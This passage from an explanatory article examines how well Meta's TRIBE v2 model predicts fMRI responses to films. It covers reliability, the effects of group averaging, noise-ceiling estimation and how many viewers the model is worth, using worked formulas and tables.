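By a common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.59 fair, 0.6 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent. The best-known result comes from a meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues (2020), which found an average ICC of 0.397 across 90 studies and concluded that the measures studied are unsuitable for research on individual differences, according to *Test–retest reliability of approach-avoidance conflict decision-making during functional magnetic resonance imaging in healthy adults*. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive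 Theory of Mind* reports that Elliott and colleagues also found ICCs of about 0.13 to 0.37 for a social task that Human Connectome Project participants repeated months apart.

Other studies found somewhat higher reliability. *The YOUth cohort study* found average ICCs of 0.44 and 0.52 for two comparisons in an inhibition task, and 0.54 and 0.64 in an emotion task. It also cites an older meta-analysis of 13 studies with a mean of 0.50 and a range from 0.16 to 0.88. Holiga, Sambataro and colleagues (2018), in *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence*, also found that reliability varied widely when they compared eight tasks in the same 30 volunteers. The cause of this variation is unclear. According to *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation in individuals with internet gaming disorder*, Elliott and colleagues found that reliability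 did not differ significantly with the type of task, its design or length, the interval between scans, how researchers had chosen the brain regions, or whether the participants were patients.

An ICC depends on how much people differ as well as on measurement error, so an ICC of 0.4 does not mean that a scan is 60 percent noise. Suppose everyone's face region responds to faces with a strength of about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between people and a measurement error of 0.1. Every scan would show a clear response, but the ICC would be only 0.5. If the standard deviation between people were 0.3, the same measurement error would give an ICC of 0.9. A low ICC can therefore mean that people are much alike. The ICC also describes the overall strength of a response, whereas the comparison with TRIBE v2 concerns when the response rises and falls.

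The error term includes more than scanner noise. Although participants' behaviour in the YOUth study's inhibition task was highly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.85, people's moods, alertness and strategies can change between visits. In a retest after several months, those changes become part of the error.

### Is the scanner to blame?

The TRIBE v2 paper compares one person with a group. An unusual reaction, a wandering mind and a noisy scanner all lower a person's score, and the comparison can't separate these causes. The Decoder lists only sources of measurement noise (heartbeat, head movement and device artifacts), so its list explains at best part of the 95 percent.

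The model's lead over single scans was widest on the 7-tesla data, which came from the Human Connectome Project. This suggests that measurement noise isn't the only reason one person's scan differs from the group average, because if it were, one might expect single scans to do best against the model where the scanner was best. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because other differences between the datasets may have affected the lead. The Human Connectome Project had by far the most people watching the same film, which makes the average cleaner and so raises the model's score. Its voxels were also small, and its films differed from those in the other datasets.

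The popular explanation is right by definition if "noise" is used in a looser sense. For a researcher who wants only the typical response to a film, noise is anything that one viewer doesn't share with the rest, including the burgled viewer's reaction to the slamming door. But a perfect scanner would still record her reaction, and a researcher studying how fear differs between people would want to keep it.

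## What does averaging across people remove, and what does it leave?

Averaging the recordings of people who watched the same film keeps what they have in common at full strength and shrinks everything else. A simple model shows how quickly the rest shrinks, but it leaves out two complications. Recordings can have things in common that aren't brain responses to the film, such as the effects of a racing heart, and some real brain responses disappear from the average because they differ between viewers.

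### The arithmetic

For this purpose, individual response, spontaneous activity and measurement noise can count as a single quantity, since none of them is shared. If every recording has a variance of one, person i's recording is

xᵢ = √r · c + √(1 − r) · uᵢ

where c is the shared signal, uᵢ is everything that belongs to person i alone, and r is the shared fraction. Both c and uᵢ have a variance of one. The model assumes that each person's u is unrelated to c and to everyone else's u, and that r is the same for everybody.

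The term √r · c is identical in every recording, so averaging doesn't change it. The u terms partly cancel, because at any moment some people's are high while others' are low, and the variance of their mean over n people is 1/n. The average therefore has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n, of which r is shared signal. Its correlation with the shared signal is the square root of that proportion:

√[r / (r + (1 − r)/n)] = √[nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)]

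*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula in terms of signal and noise variances.

Nobody can observe c directly. What d'Ascoli and colleagues measured is the correlation between one person and the average of the N − 1 others. A single recording correlates with c at √r, and the others' average correlates with c at the value given by the formula for N − 1 people. Since c is all that the two have in common, their correlation is the product:

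√r × √[(N − 1)r / (1 + (N − 2)r)]

In a large group the second factor is close to 1, so the result is close to √r. In an example from Nastase and colleagues, the shared fraction is one half, so two people correlate at about 0.5, but one person correlates with the average of many others at about 0.71.

### The shared fraction in the Human Connectome Project data

Squaring the median person's score of about 0.2 gave a rough shared fraction of 4 to 5 percent. The last formula, with N = 176, puts r at about 0.045. With that value, the first formula shows how good an average of any size should be. (Like the rough estimate, these figures are not in the TRIBE v2 paper.)

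| People averaged | Correlation with the shared signal | Shared signal as a share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 176 | 0.94 | 89% |

Neither a single recording nor an average of five people matches the shared signal well. The first few people added to an average improve it the most. Going from one person to 10 raises the correlation with the shared signal by 0.36, while going from 50 to 176 raises it by only 0.10. Reaching a correlation of 0.99 would take more than 1,000 people. An average of eight people, about as many as watched each film in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, would reach only 0.52 if the shared fraction were the same there.

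### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of 0.2 is approximate because it is half of a group score that d'Ascoli and colleagues give only as "near 0.4". If the true group score were between 0.35 and 0.45 and the median person's score were half of that, r would be between 0.035 and 0.056. This uncertainty makes little difference for large groups. The correlation would be between 0.93 and 0.95 for 176 people, and between 0.52 and 0.61 for 10 people.

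A bigger problem is that 0.2 appears to be an average over the whole cortex, and regions differ widely. Suppose half of the cortex had a shared fraction of 0.14 and the other half had one of 0.003. The typical person would still score 0.2 overall. But the average of 176 people would correlate with the shared signal at 0.98 in one half and 0.59 in the other, for a mean of 0.79 instead of 0.94. The correlations in the table are calculated for a uniform cortex, so they are probably somewhat too high for a real one.

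*Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* (Li, Eickhoff and Weis, 2025) shows large differences between brain regions. The study used recordings from 178 Human Connectome Project participants who watched a series of short film clips. After averaging the signal within each of 436 regions, the researchers found the single time course that best accounted for all participants' recordings in that region. It accounted for between 2.5 and 63.8 percent of the variance, depending on the region, with the highest values in visual and auditory areas. If these percentages were the fraction of variance in each person's recording that is shared across people, one person's recording in the best region would correlate with the shared signal at 0.80, while an average of 10 people in the worst region would reach only 0.45.

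The figure also depended on the clip. Averaged over all regions, it was 20.9 percent for a clip from *Inception* and 7.9 percent for a clip of natural scenery with no people or speech. Both are well above 4.5 percent, but they aren't directly comparable with it because averaging within a region removes some noise before viewers are compared, and Li and colleagues picked the best-fitting time course for each region.

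The assumption that people are independent is also only approximately true here, because the Human Connectome Project recruited twins. In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026) count 51 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins among the 178 participants who completed every film run. Identical twins' recordings were 59 percent more alike than those of unrelated people. But this hardly affects the estimate of r, because each person has at most one twin among the 175 others, and making one of 175 correlations 59 percent larger raises their mean by about 0.3 percent.

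### Heartbeats, eye movements and film cuts

Averaging removes a heartbeat or a breath only if it comes at a different moment in each person. But films can synchronise the body as well as the brain. According to *Cognitive processing of a common stimulus synchronizes brains, hearts, and eyes*, heart rate, gaze and pupil size can all correlate between people who take in the same stimulus separately. Their heart rates can rise and fall together without individual beats falling at the same instant.

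Heart rate can follow a story's plot as well as sudden noises or flashes. *Narrative predicts cardiac synchrony in audiences* describes a comparison between people who only heard a story and people who only saw it. The two groups had no sounds or images in common, so any correlation between their heart rates had to come from the narrative. Bodily effects are therefore hard to separate from brain activity, because brain regions that follow the story may respond at the same moments as the heart.

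Changes in heart rate and breathing affect the BOLD signal through blood flow. *Physiological recordings*, a review of how to measure such changes during scanning, warns that they are a particular problem when they coincide with the task. Under normal conditions, the effect of raised carbon dioxide largely adds to the effect of neural activity. A scare that makes everyone hold their breath, which raises carbon dioxide, would therefore cause an extra rise in everyone's signal that averaging would not remove.

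Averaging makes such effects more prominent. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the shared signal came from heart rate and breathing. That tenth would make up about 0.45 percent of the variance in one person's recording, but about 9 percent in the average of 176 people. Its share grows by a factor of 20, as does that of the brain's own shared response, because averaging removes the noise that had hidden them both.

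The Human Connectome Project recordings contain a hint of such effects. Gruskin and colleagues split the signal into frequency bands and found that viewers were still partly synchronised in the fastest band, above 0.14 cycles per second, which is faster than BOLD responses to neural activity. The researchers suggest that heartbeat and breathing may be responsible, even though an automated procedure had already removed much of the noise from the data.

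Eye movements raise a similar issue, because viewers of a professionally made film tend to look at the same part of the screen at the same time. *Mapping brain function during naturalistic viewing using high-density diffuse optical tomography* reports a test that used light instead of a magnet to record blood oxygen in four people. They watched a film once normally and once while staring at a cross in the middle of the screen. Activity in the visual cortex was synchronised across viewers in both conditions. But recordings from normal viewing matched those from fixed viewing less well, so part of the shared signal depended on where people were looking.

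Lu and colleagues marked every cut in their clip from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* and weighted each one by how much the picture changed. They found that the cuts also partly caused the reproducible responses in many brain areas, especially along the visual pathway involved in recognising objects. These are real responses to the film, but a researcher could easily mistake a response to a sudden change of picture for a response to the face that appears after the cut.

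Whether any of this counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. Maier and colleagues treat changes in heart rate or gaze at specific events as part of the signal, because they recur and a model of the stimulus could in principle predict them. That is reasonable for scoring a model against recordings, where TRIBE v2's score would improve if it predicted when viewers' hearts speed up, just as it would if it predicted when their visual cortex responds. A researcher who wants to know what neurons are doing needs to remove these effects by some means other than averaging. Nastase and colleagues suggest subtracting the signal found in the brain's white matter and in the fluid around the brain. This helps somewhat, but it can also remove part of the response of interest.

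### Blurred detail

Averaging also assumes that a given vertex has the same function in everyone. Suppose four people each have a face-responsive patch three vertices wide in a row of six vertices, and each person's patch starts one vertex further along than the previous person's.

| | Vertex 1 | Vertex 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 | Vertex 5 | Vertex 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
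| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average shows a patch six vertices wide that never reaches full strength and fades gradually at the edges. None of the four brains shows this pattern. Scanning more people would remove noise from the average but wouldn't sharpen it.

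Blurring matters more for fine maps than for coarse ones. Nastase and colleagues note that centimetre-scale maps are fairly consistent between people, but that slight misalignments can dramatically reduce correlations when researchers measure at high resolution without smoothing. In the primary visual cortex, for example, the map of distance from the centre of gaze varies over centimetres, while the map of line orientation varies over less than a millimetre. A group average can preserve the first map but has little chance of preserving the second.

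The averages in the TRIBE v2 comparison may be blurrier than they had to be. d'Ascoli and colleagues started with recordings already warped to fit a standard three-dimensional brain, then read off the values where a standard surface passes through that brain, rather than tracing the folds of each person's own cortex.

Aligning brains by their responses instead of their anatomy is one way to estimate how much averaging removes. A technique called hyperalignment finds, for each person, the combination of neighbouring vertices that best matches other people's responses to the same material. *Hyperalignment*, an overview of the technique, reports that it nearly doubled the correlation between people's responses to a film. If it doubled the correlation here from r = 0.045 to 0.09, an average of about 43 people would be as close to the shared signal as an average of about 90 is now.

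Identical twins' brains also respond similarly to films partly because the same responses occur in the same places. When Gruskin and colleagues hyperaligned the Human Connectome Project data, their estimate of how much genes influence people's responses to the films fell by about a quarter to a third.

But better alignment doesn't make everyone's recordings agree. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* reports that hyperalignment raised the one-against-the-rest correlation throughout the cortex, but that the correlation stayed low in some regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the central sulcus, which borders the brain's main movement area. These regions may have little to do with watching a film. Hyperalignment also usually needs everyone to have seen the same material. Papathanasiou and colleagues avoid this by matching each person's responses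 to the features of an image-recognition network, although they have tested the method only on still pictures.

### Responses that cancel

Even perfectly aligned brains can respond to a scene in different ways. For example, two people might watch a character get arrested. One is delighted, and over five seconds the signal at some vertex runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The other is dismayed, and the signal at the same vertex runs 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. Their average is zero throughout, as if this part of the brain had not responded to the scene. Yet both people responded strongly, and each person would respond the same way again at a second viewing.

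An uneven split is less obvious and arguably more misleading. If 60 people in a group of 100 respond like the first viewer and 40 like the second, the average follows the first viewer's time course at a fifth of its strength. Correlation ignores strength, so a model that predicted the majority's response would correlate perfectly with the average while predicting the opposite of the other 40 people's responses.

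Differences in timing can also produce an average that matches no individual viewer's response. If one viewer understands a plot twist immediately and another understands it 20 seconds later, their average response has two peaks of half the height, although each viewer's own response had only one.

Experiments confirm that people can respond differently to the same story. Nastase and colleagues describe one in which two groups heard the same story after short introductions that led them to interpret it differently. In higher-level brain areas, people's responses were more like those of their own group than those of the other group. Averaging all the listeners would mix responses to two interpretations, and the result might not match either. Nastase and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who interpreted an ambiguous stimulus similarly had similar brain responses.

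Maier and colleagues show mathematically why a large group doesn't solve this problem. Even when people differ, the average becomes more stable as the group grows, and the score a perfect model could achieve against it approaches 1. But the average converges on the mean of everyone's repeatable responses, which can be extremely reliable without resembling any one person's.

The group average may therefore match nobody's brain, but it is still the right target for a model that has to make one prediction for everybody. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*, which describes one of the collections Meta used for testing, treats the average of the other listeners as a stand-in for the best model that works across people. It adds that a model built for one person may capture more of that person's response. By the estimate above, even the shared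 signal with all noise removed would correlate at only about 0.21 with a typical viewer's recording.

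## How close is the prediction to the best possible score?

Real recordings contain noise that no model can predict, so even a perfect prediction of the shared signal would correlate with them at less than 1. The highest correlation a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. TRIBE v2's group score of about 0.4 would be close to the best possible if the ceiling were 0.45, but far from it if the ceiling were 0.95.

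The best possible score depends on what the model predicts. In the Human Connectome Project data, it is about 0.21 for one person's recording and about 0.94 for the average of all 176 people's recordings.

### The highest correlation a model can reach

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the noise ceiling from first principles. A recording is the sum y = s + e, where s is the average response to each moment of the film over infinitely many repetitions, and e is the part that changes between repetitions.

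1. A model's prediction depends only on the film, so it cannot covary with e. Its covariance with the recording is therefore the same as its covariance with s.
2. Among all predictions with the same variance, s itself (suitably rescaled) has the highest covariance with s.
3. The best possible score is therefore the correlation between s and y, which is √[Var(s) / Var(y)].

The ratio inside the square root is called the reliability of the data. If a quarter of the variance is reproducible, the reliability is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5.

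*Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "test-data-noise ceiling", because only noise in the test data lowers it. It is the score expected from an ideal model that has learned from unlimited training data. A real model learns from a limited number of noisy recordings, so it usually scores below the ceiling even if its design is flawless. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues say that a more realistic ceiling would take these training limits into account, but that nobody had yet proposed one.

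### One recording or an average

Suppose that a model makes the same prediction for everybody, as TRIBE v2 does for new people. The best it can do is to predict the shared signal, which makes up a fraction r of the variance in each recording. Its ceilings are then

- for one recording: √r
- for the average of n recordings: √[nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)]

The first formula does not include the number of people, n, because scanning more people does not make any one recording cleaner. The second formula, introduced earlier, gives how well an average matches the shared signal, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

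The next table uses the estimate of r = 0.045 from the Human Connectome Project. The group sizes are roughly how many people received the same stimulus in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, Narratives, Le Petit Prince and the Human Connectome Project. The last column is for one hypothetical prediction that correlates with the shared signal at 0.42 in every case. None of these figures comes from the TRIBE v2 paper.

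| People averaged | Ceiling for one recording | Ceiling for the average | Group score of the hypothetical prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 33 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 38 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 176 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The prediction is equally good in every row, but its group score is almost twice as high with 176 people as with eight. The real value of r probably differs between the four datasets, because their scanners and stimuli differed. Even so, a higher group score on one dataset doesn't show that the model predicted it better.

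A model fitted to one person has a higher maximum possible score on that person's recording, because it can also learn the individual response. In the invented group B earlier, 5 percent of the variance is shared signal and 45 percent is individual response, so a model that makes one prediction for everybody can reach a correlation of at most √0.05, or 0.22. A model fitted to each viewer could reach √0.50, or 0.71.

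Researchers in this field mostly use the noise ceiling for individual recordings. Maier and colleagues list 23 papers that estimate noise ceilings. Only three report models fitted to an average across participants, and one of those also reports models fitted to individuals. A reader used to the individual ceiling could easily compare TRIBE v2's group score with it by mistake.

### Estimating the ceiling of an average

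Researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated recordings agree. The recordings can come from one person watching several times or from several people watching once each. Two methods are common when the target is an average.

**Split halves.** Divide the 176 people at random into two groups of 88, average each group's recordings, and correlate the two averages. If r is 0.045, this correlation should be about 0.81. It understates the reliability of the full average, because an average of 88 people has twice as much noise variance as an average of 176. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the difference. If h is the correlation between the halves, then

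reliability = 2h / (1 + h), and ceiling = √[2h / (1 + h)]

Here the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula in 1910 to calculate how much more reliable a mental test becomes with more questions. It assumes that every repetition has the same expected response, with independent noise of the same size.

The result of a single random split depends partly on chance, so researchers average over many splits. The method works badly where the signal is weak, because the two halves may then correlate negatively by chance, and a negative number has no real square root. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the ceiling to zero in such cases. Maier and colleagues point out that this makes the average too high, because estimates that are too low by chance get cut off at zero while those that are too high remain. The bias shrinks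 as recordings get longer.

**Across-trial variance.** At each second, measure how widely the 176 people's values scatter, and average this variance over the film. Dividing it by 176 gives the noise variance that remains in the group average. If V is the variance of the group average over time and S is the variance across people, the ceiling is

√[(V − S/n) / V]

With r = 0.045, V is about 0.0504 and S is 0.955, which again gives 0.94. This method doesn't require splitting the data. In simulations by Lage-Castellanos and colleagues, this kind of calculation gave results similar to those from split halves and came close to the true ceiling under several kinds of noise.

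### Estimating the ceiling of one recording

Researchers usually estimate the best possible score for predicting a single recording by correlating each person's recording with the average of everyone else's. This leave-one-out correlation is the same calculation as Meta's one-against-the-rest correlation. It slightly underestimates the best possible score because the average of the others still contains some noise.

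Some researchers also correlate each person with an average that includes that person, which makes the correlation too high. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes a common practice of using the two results as lower and upper bounds on the ceiling.

With 176 people and r = 0.045, the bounds would be 0.20 and 0.22, close to the true value of 0.21. With nine people, they would be 0.11 and 0.39, too wide a range to be much use.

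The leave-one-out correlation can also be corrected for noise in the others' average. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* does this by squaring a person's correlation with the rest of the group and dividing by the reliability of the group average. The result is a minimum for the reliability of that person's data. For the Human Connectome Project, 0.2² / 0.89 is about 0.045, the same as the earlier estimate of r.

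### A missing square root

*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) points out that split-half reliability is the highest share of the variance that a model could explain. The highest correlation a model could reach is the square root of that share. Because split-half reliability looks like a correlation, researchers can mistake it for the highest correlation and leave out the square root. This makes the ceiling too low, so the model looks closer to perfect than it is. The paper's analysis of the literature suggests that most researchers who use split halves make this mistake.

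*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe streets look with people's ratings, and its results show how much the square root can matter. The two halves of the ratings correlated at 0.356. The Spearman-Brown formula turns this into a reliability of 0.525, and the square root gives a ceiling of about 0.72, slightly below the 0.737 printed in the paper. The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.262, which is a little over a third of the ceiling but would be about half if 0.525 were mistaken for the ceiling.

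The mistake would lower the ceiling only from 0.94 to 0.89 for the average of 176 people, but from 0.21 to 0.045 for one person's recording.

The formula uses the square root of the reliability only when the score is a correlation. If researchers report a model's explained variance instead, they should compare it with the reliability itself, as Maier and colleagues note in a checklist of common errors.

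### When the repetitions are different people

Maier and colleagues tested how accurate these methods are with mathematics and simulated data. They generated the simulated recordings themselves, so they knew the true ceilings and could compare the estimates with them.

The simulated brain was a grid of 100 voxels. Each underlying signal was strongest at one point on the grid and faded with distance. The researchers kept those points fixed to imitate repeated viewings by one person, but moved each point by a random amount for every person to imitate different people, just as a face-responsive patch lies in a slightly different place in every brain.

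They also applied the methods to three real datasets:

- fMRI recordings from one person's primary visual cortex, with 100 images shown 12 times each
- EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from one person, with 200 images shown 80 times each
- fMRI recordings from 16 people who each watched the first episode of the television series *Sherlock* once

The true ceiling of real data is unknown, so the researchers could only check whether the estimates changed with the number of repetitions as their mathematics predicted. The estimates broadly matched that prediction.

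When the repetitions were identical, split halves and across-trial variance both matched the true ceiling of the average, apart from the upward bias for weak signals. As the number of identical repetitions grew, the leave-one-out correlation rose toward the single-recording ceiling, and the version that includes the person fell toward it.

When the repetitions were different people, all of the methods gave ceilings that were too low. Split halves and across-trial variance treat consistent differences between people as noise, but a model that captured how each of the 16 *Sherlock* viewers responds could predict those differences and their effect on the average. That effect and the resulting error in the ceiling both shrink as the group grows.

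For single recordings, the error remains even in a large group, where both correlation methods settle on the same value below the true ceiling. In the simulations, the supposed upper bound was already too low with about eight people. In group B, both methods would approach 0.22, although a model fitted to each viewer could reach 0.71.

A fifth method trains a linear model to predict one person's recording from everyone else's, then extrapolates to an infinitely large group. In principle this can allow for differences between people, but with recordings of realistic length, the linear model makes too many errors on new data. The usual extrapolation also gives too low a ceiling. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers so often report encoding models that beat this type of noise ceiling.

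They advise reporting a range when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. The bottom of the range is the raw score, which assumes a ceiling of 1, and the top is the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1.

The error for single recordings arises because encoding models usually make a separate prediction for each person. Maier and colleagues note that it doesn't affect methods that make one prediction for everybody. TRIBE v2 makes one prediction for all new viewers, so √r is the right ceiling for its score against a single recording. The one-against-the-rest correlation is a fair estimate of that ceiling.

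### TRIBE v2's group score and its ceiling

The median person's one-against-the-rest correlation was about 0.2, and TRIBE v2's group score was about 0.4. The 0.2 estimates the noise ceiling, or highest possible score, for predicting one person's recording. It isn't the ceiling for the group score, because Meta scored the model against the average of 176 people's recordings.

In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) show how to match the ceiling, or best possible score, to the data being predicted. When they predicted one participant from others, the ceiling was the correlation between that participant and the pooled data of the rest. When they predicted the pooled data, they used split halves of that data to set the ceiling.

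The same distinction applies when people rate things. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) describes the leave-one-out correlation as "human-level performance", meaning that a model that reaches it does as well as a typical rater. An ideal model that predicts the average rating would score higher. In those terms, TRIBE v2 matched the group average better than a typical viewer did, which is impressive but possible. A model's score can also slightly exceed a ceiling by chance, because any real dataset is finite.

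The text of the TRIBE v2 paper gives no noise ceiling for the group score. Dividing the score of 0.4 by the estimated ceiling of 0.94 gives about 0.43. This estimates the prediction's correlation with the shared signal itself, without the noise left in the average. Squaring it shows that the prediction explains about 18 percent of the shared signal's variance.

The true ceiling could be higher than 0.94, because the average of these 176 people still contains a trace of their individual responses, which a model with information about those people could predict. If individual responses made up 45 percent of each recording, as in group B, the ceiling for such a model would be about 0.97. The ceiling cannot exceed 1, so the range that Maier and colleagues recommend runs from 0.40 to 0.42, or from 16 to 18 percent of the variance.

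Noise in the group average explains very little of the model's shortfall. If the average had no noise, the expected score would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42. At least 80 percent of the variance in the shared signal would remain unexplained, and in principle a better model could predict it.

Comparing the same prediction with single recordings would give a much lower score. A prediction that correlates with the shared signal at 0.42 should correlate with a typical person's recording at about 0.42 × 0.21, or 0.09. The best possible score for a single recording is 0.21, so the prediction would still reach 42 percent of it.

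### Why 16 to 18 percent is only an illustration

The range from 16 to 18 percent reflects uncertainty about the ceiling but not about the score. Using the group scores considered earlier, the top of the range would be 14 percent for a score of 0.35 and 22 percent for a score of 0.45, instead of 18.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the whole cortex as one typical location. Suppose, as before, that the shared fraction is 0.14 in half of the cortex and 0.003 in the other half. The ceilings are then 0.98 and 0.59. An overall group score of 0.4 could come about in different ways, such as these two:

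| | Group score, first half | Group score, second half | Mean share of the ceiling | Mean share of the shared signal's variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally high everywhere | 0.4 | 0.4 | 54% | 31% |
| High where people respond alike | 0.7 | 0.1 | 44% | 27% |

The second pattern is more realistic, since encoding models tend to do better in regions where people respond alike. In both patterns, the model explains considerably more of the shared signal than 16 to 18 percent. In the first pattern, dividing by a low ceiling in the second half of the cortex raises the result. In the second pattern, the result is higher mainly because squaring gives a few high correlations much more weight. For example, the mean of 0.7 and 0.1 is 0.4, which squares to 0.16, but the mean of their squares is 0.25. The true figure could therefore be well above 18 percent, although neither example comes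 close to a perfect prediction.

A proper estimate needs three numbers for each vertex: the model's group score, the variance of the group average over time, and the variance across people. The two variances give the vertex's ceiling by the across-trial variance method. Researchers could then divide each vertex's score by its ceiling before averaging over the brain. They would have to leave out vertices with ceilings close to zero, because dividing by a small, uncertain number can give wildly inaccurate results.

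Papathanasiou and colleagues made a similar comparison for each voxel in recordings of people looking at photographs. Their method reconstructs a recording from a compressed version of it, so a score above 100 percent of the ceiling was a sign that it had copied noise from the input. TRIBE v2 never receives the test recordings, so it cannot copy their noise. A score above 100 percent at some vertex would probably come from chance or from a ceiling estimate that was too low.

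Outside researchers could do this calculation with the released model and the Human Connectome Project film recordings.

### More training data still helps

A noise ceiling assumes unlimited training data, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from having too little. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested this by training TRIBE v2 on different numbers of hours per person from the Courtois NeuroMod recordings. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours, with no sign of levelling off. They say this suggests that "the ceiling for predicting human brain activity is yet to be reached".

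A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. If going from 10 to 20 hours raised the score by 0.01, the next 0.01 would take another 20 hours, and the one after that another 40. The four volunteers had already spent an average of 67 hours each in the scanner. The trend cannot continue forever, because no correlation can exceed its noise ceiling.

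The experiment suggests that the model can still improve, but it doesn't show by how much. It measured how well the model predicted new recordings from the four people it had trained on, rather than the group score. More hours per person help the model learn those four people's individual responses as well as the responses that everyone shares. Predictions for new people may therefore improve more with additional volunteers than with more hours from the same four.

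Some of the gap probably comes from the model's design. D'Ascoli and colleagues expect that averaging the video model's output over the whole picture makes predictions worse in the early visual areas, where neighbouring points on the cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. Viewers tend to respond similarly in these areas, so the ceilings there should be relatively high. More scanning would not restore the missing information about where things are on the screen, but a model that kept it might score higher with the same training data.

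## How hard is it to beat a single scan?

In the Human Connectome Project data, a typical person's recording accounts for only about 4.5 percent of the variance in the shared signal. Any model that accounts for more would match the group average better than the median person's recording does. TRIBE v2 accounts for about 18 percent, well above this low threshold.

### A prediction worth four or five people

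Another way to express the result is to ask how many people's recordings someone would have to average to do as well as the model. The formula for how well an average of n people matches the shared signal can be turned around to give n. If c is the prediction's correlation with the shared signal, then

n = c²(1 − r) / [r(1 − c²)]

With the earlier estimates of c = 0.42 and r = 0.045, c² is 0.176. The top line is 0.176 × 0.955, or 0.168, and the bottom line is 0.045 × 0.824, or 0.037. Dividing gives about 4.5. As a check, an average of four people should correlate with the shared signal at 0.40 and an average of five at 0.44. (None of this is in the TRIBE v2 paper.)

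When r is small, n is roughly the square of the ratio between the model's score and the median person's, so a model that scores twice as high is equivalent to a little over four people. The estimate depends mostly on how exact "two-fold" is. A ratio of 1.8 would make the prediction equivalent to 3.7 people, and 2.2 would make it equivalent to 5.7.

Differences between brain regions matter more. The next table gives the expected correlation between an average of a few people and the average of everyone else in the cohort. One column assumes the shared fraction is the same across the cortex, and the other uses the earlier example, where it is 0.14 in half of the cortex and 0.003 in the rest.

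| People averaged | Uniform cortex | Uneven cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

In the uneven cortex, the average of seven people's recordings is needed to reach TRIBE v2's score of 0.4. Meta could replace these estimates with a measurement by drawing random groups of two, five and 10 people, averaging each group's recordings, and correlating the result with the average of everyone else.

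### The number needed to beat

The idea of measuring a model by the number of people needed to beat it comes from research on language. Psychologists often need ratings of words, such as how concrete "bow" is when it means part of a ship, which they get by averaging many people's answers. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, asked how many people it takes to do better than GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and called this the "number needed to beat".

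Trott used published ratings as the standard and recruited new participants to rate the same items. He averaged the answers of random groups of one or more participants and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated with the published ratings significantly better than GPT-4's answers did. The last column below applies the formula for n to his correlations and is not in his paper.

| Ratings | GPT-4 | Average person | Number needed to beat | People by the formula |
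| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Relatedness of two uses of a word | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Iconicity (whether a word sounds like its meaning) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 | 3.5 |
| Valence (positive or negative) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 | 3.0 |

The formula gives the break-even point, so the number needed to beat should be the next whole number up. This holds for concreteness and relatedness, but iconicity, and especially valence, took many more people than the formula suggests. This may be because the formula treats all participants as equally reliable, and they weren't. For TRIBE v2 the formula implies a number needed to beat of five, but given the valence result, a direct test might give a rather different answer.

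The results also depend on the type of correlation. The table uses rank correlations. With Pearson correlations, which Meta uses, GPT-4 did no better than the average person on relatedness, but no group Trott tested beat it on valence.

The idea is older than Trott's name for it. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, defined "rater equivalence" as the size of the smallest panel of human raters that outscores a classifier. They warn that combining the raters' answers badly lowers the panel's score and so inflates this number. This is a concern for brain scans because Meta averaged brains it had aligned by anatomy alone. Suppose hyperalignment, which matches brains by their responses, doubled r to 0.09, and the prediction still correlated with the shared signal at 0.42. The prediction would then match the average of only about two people's scans.

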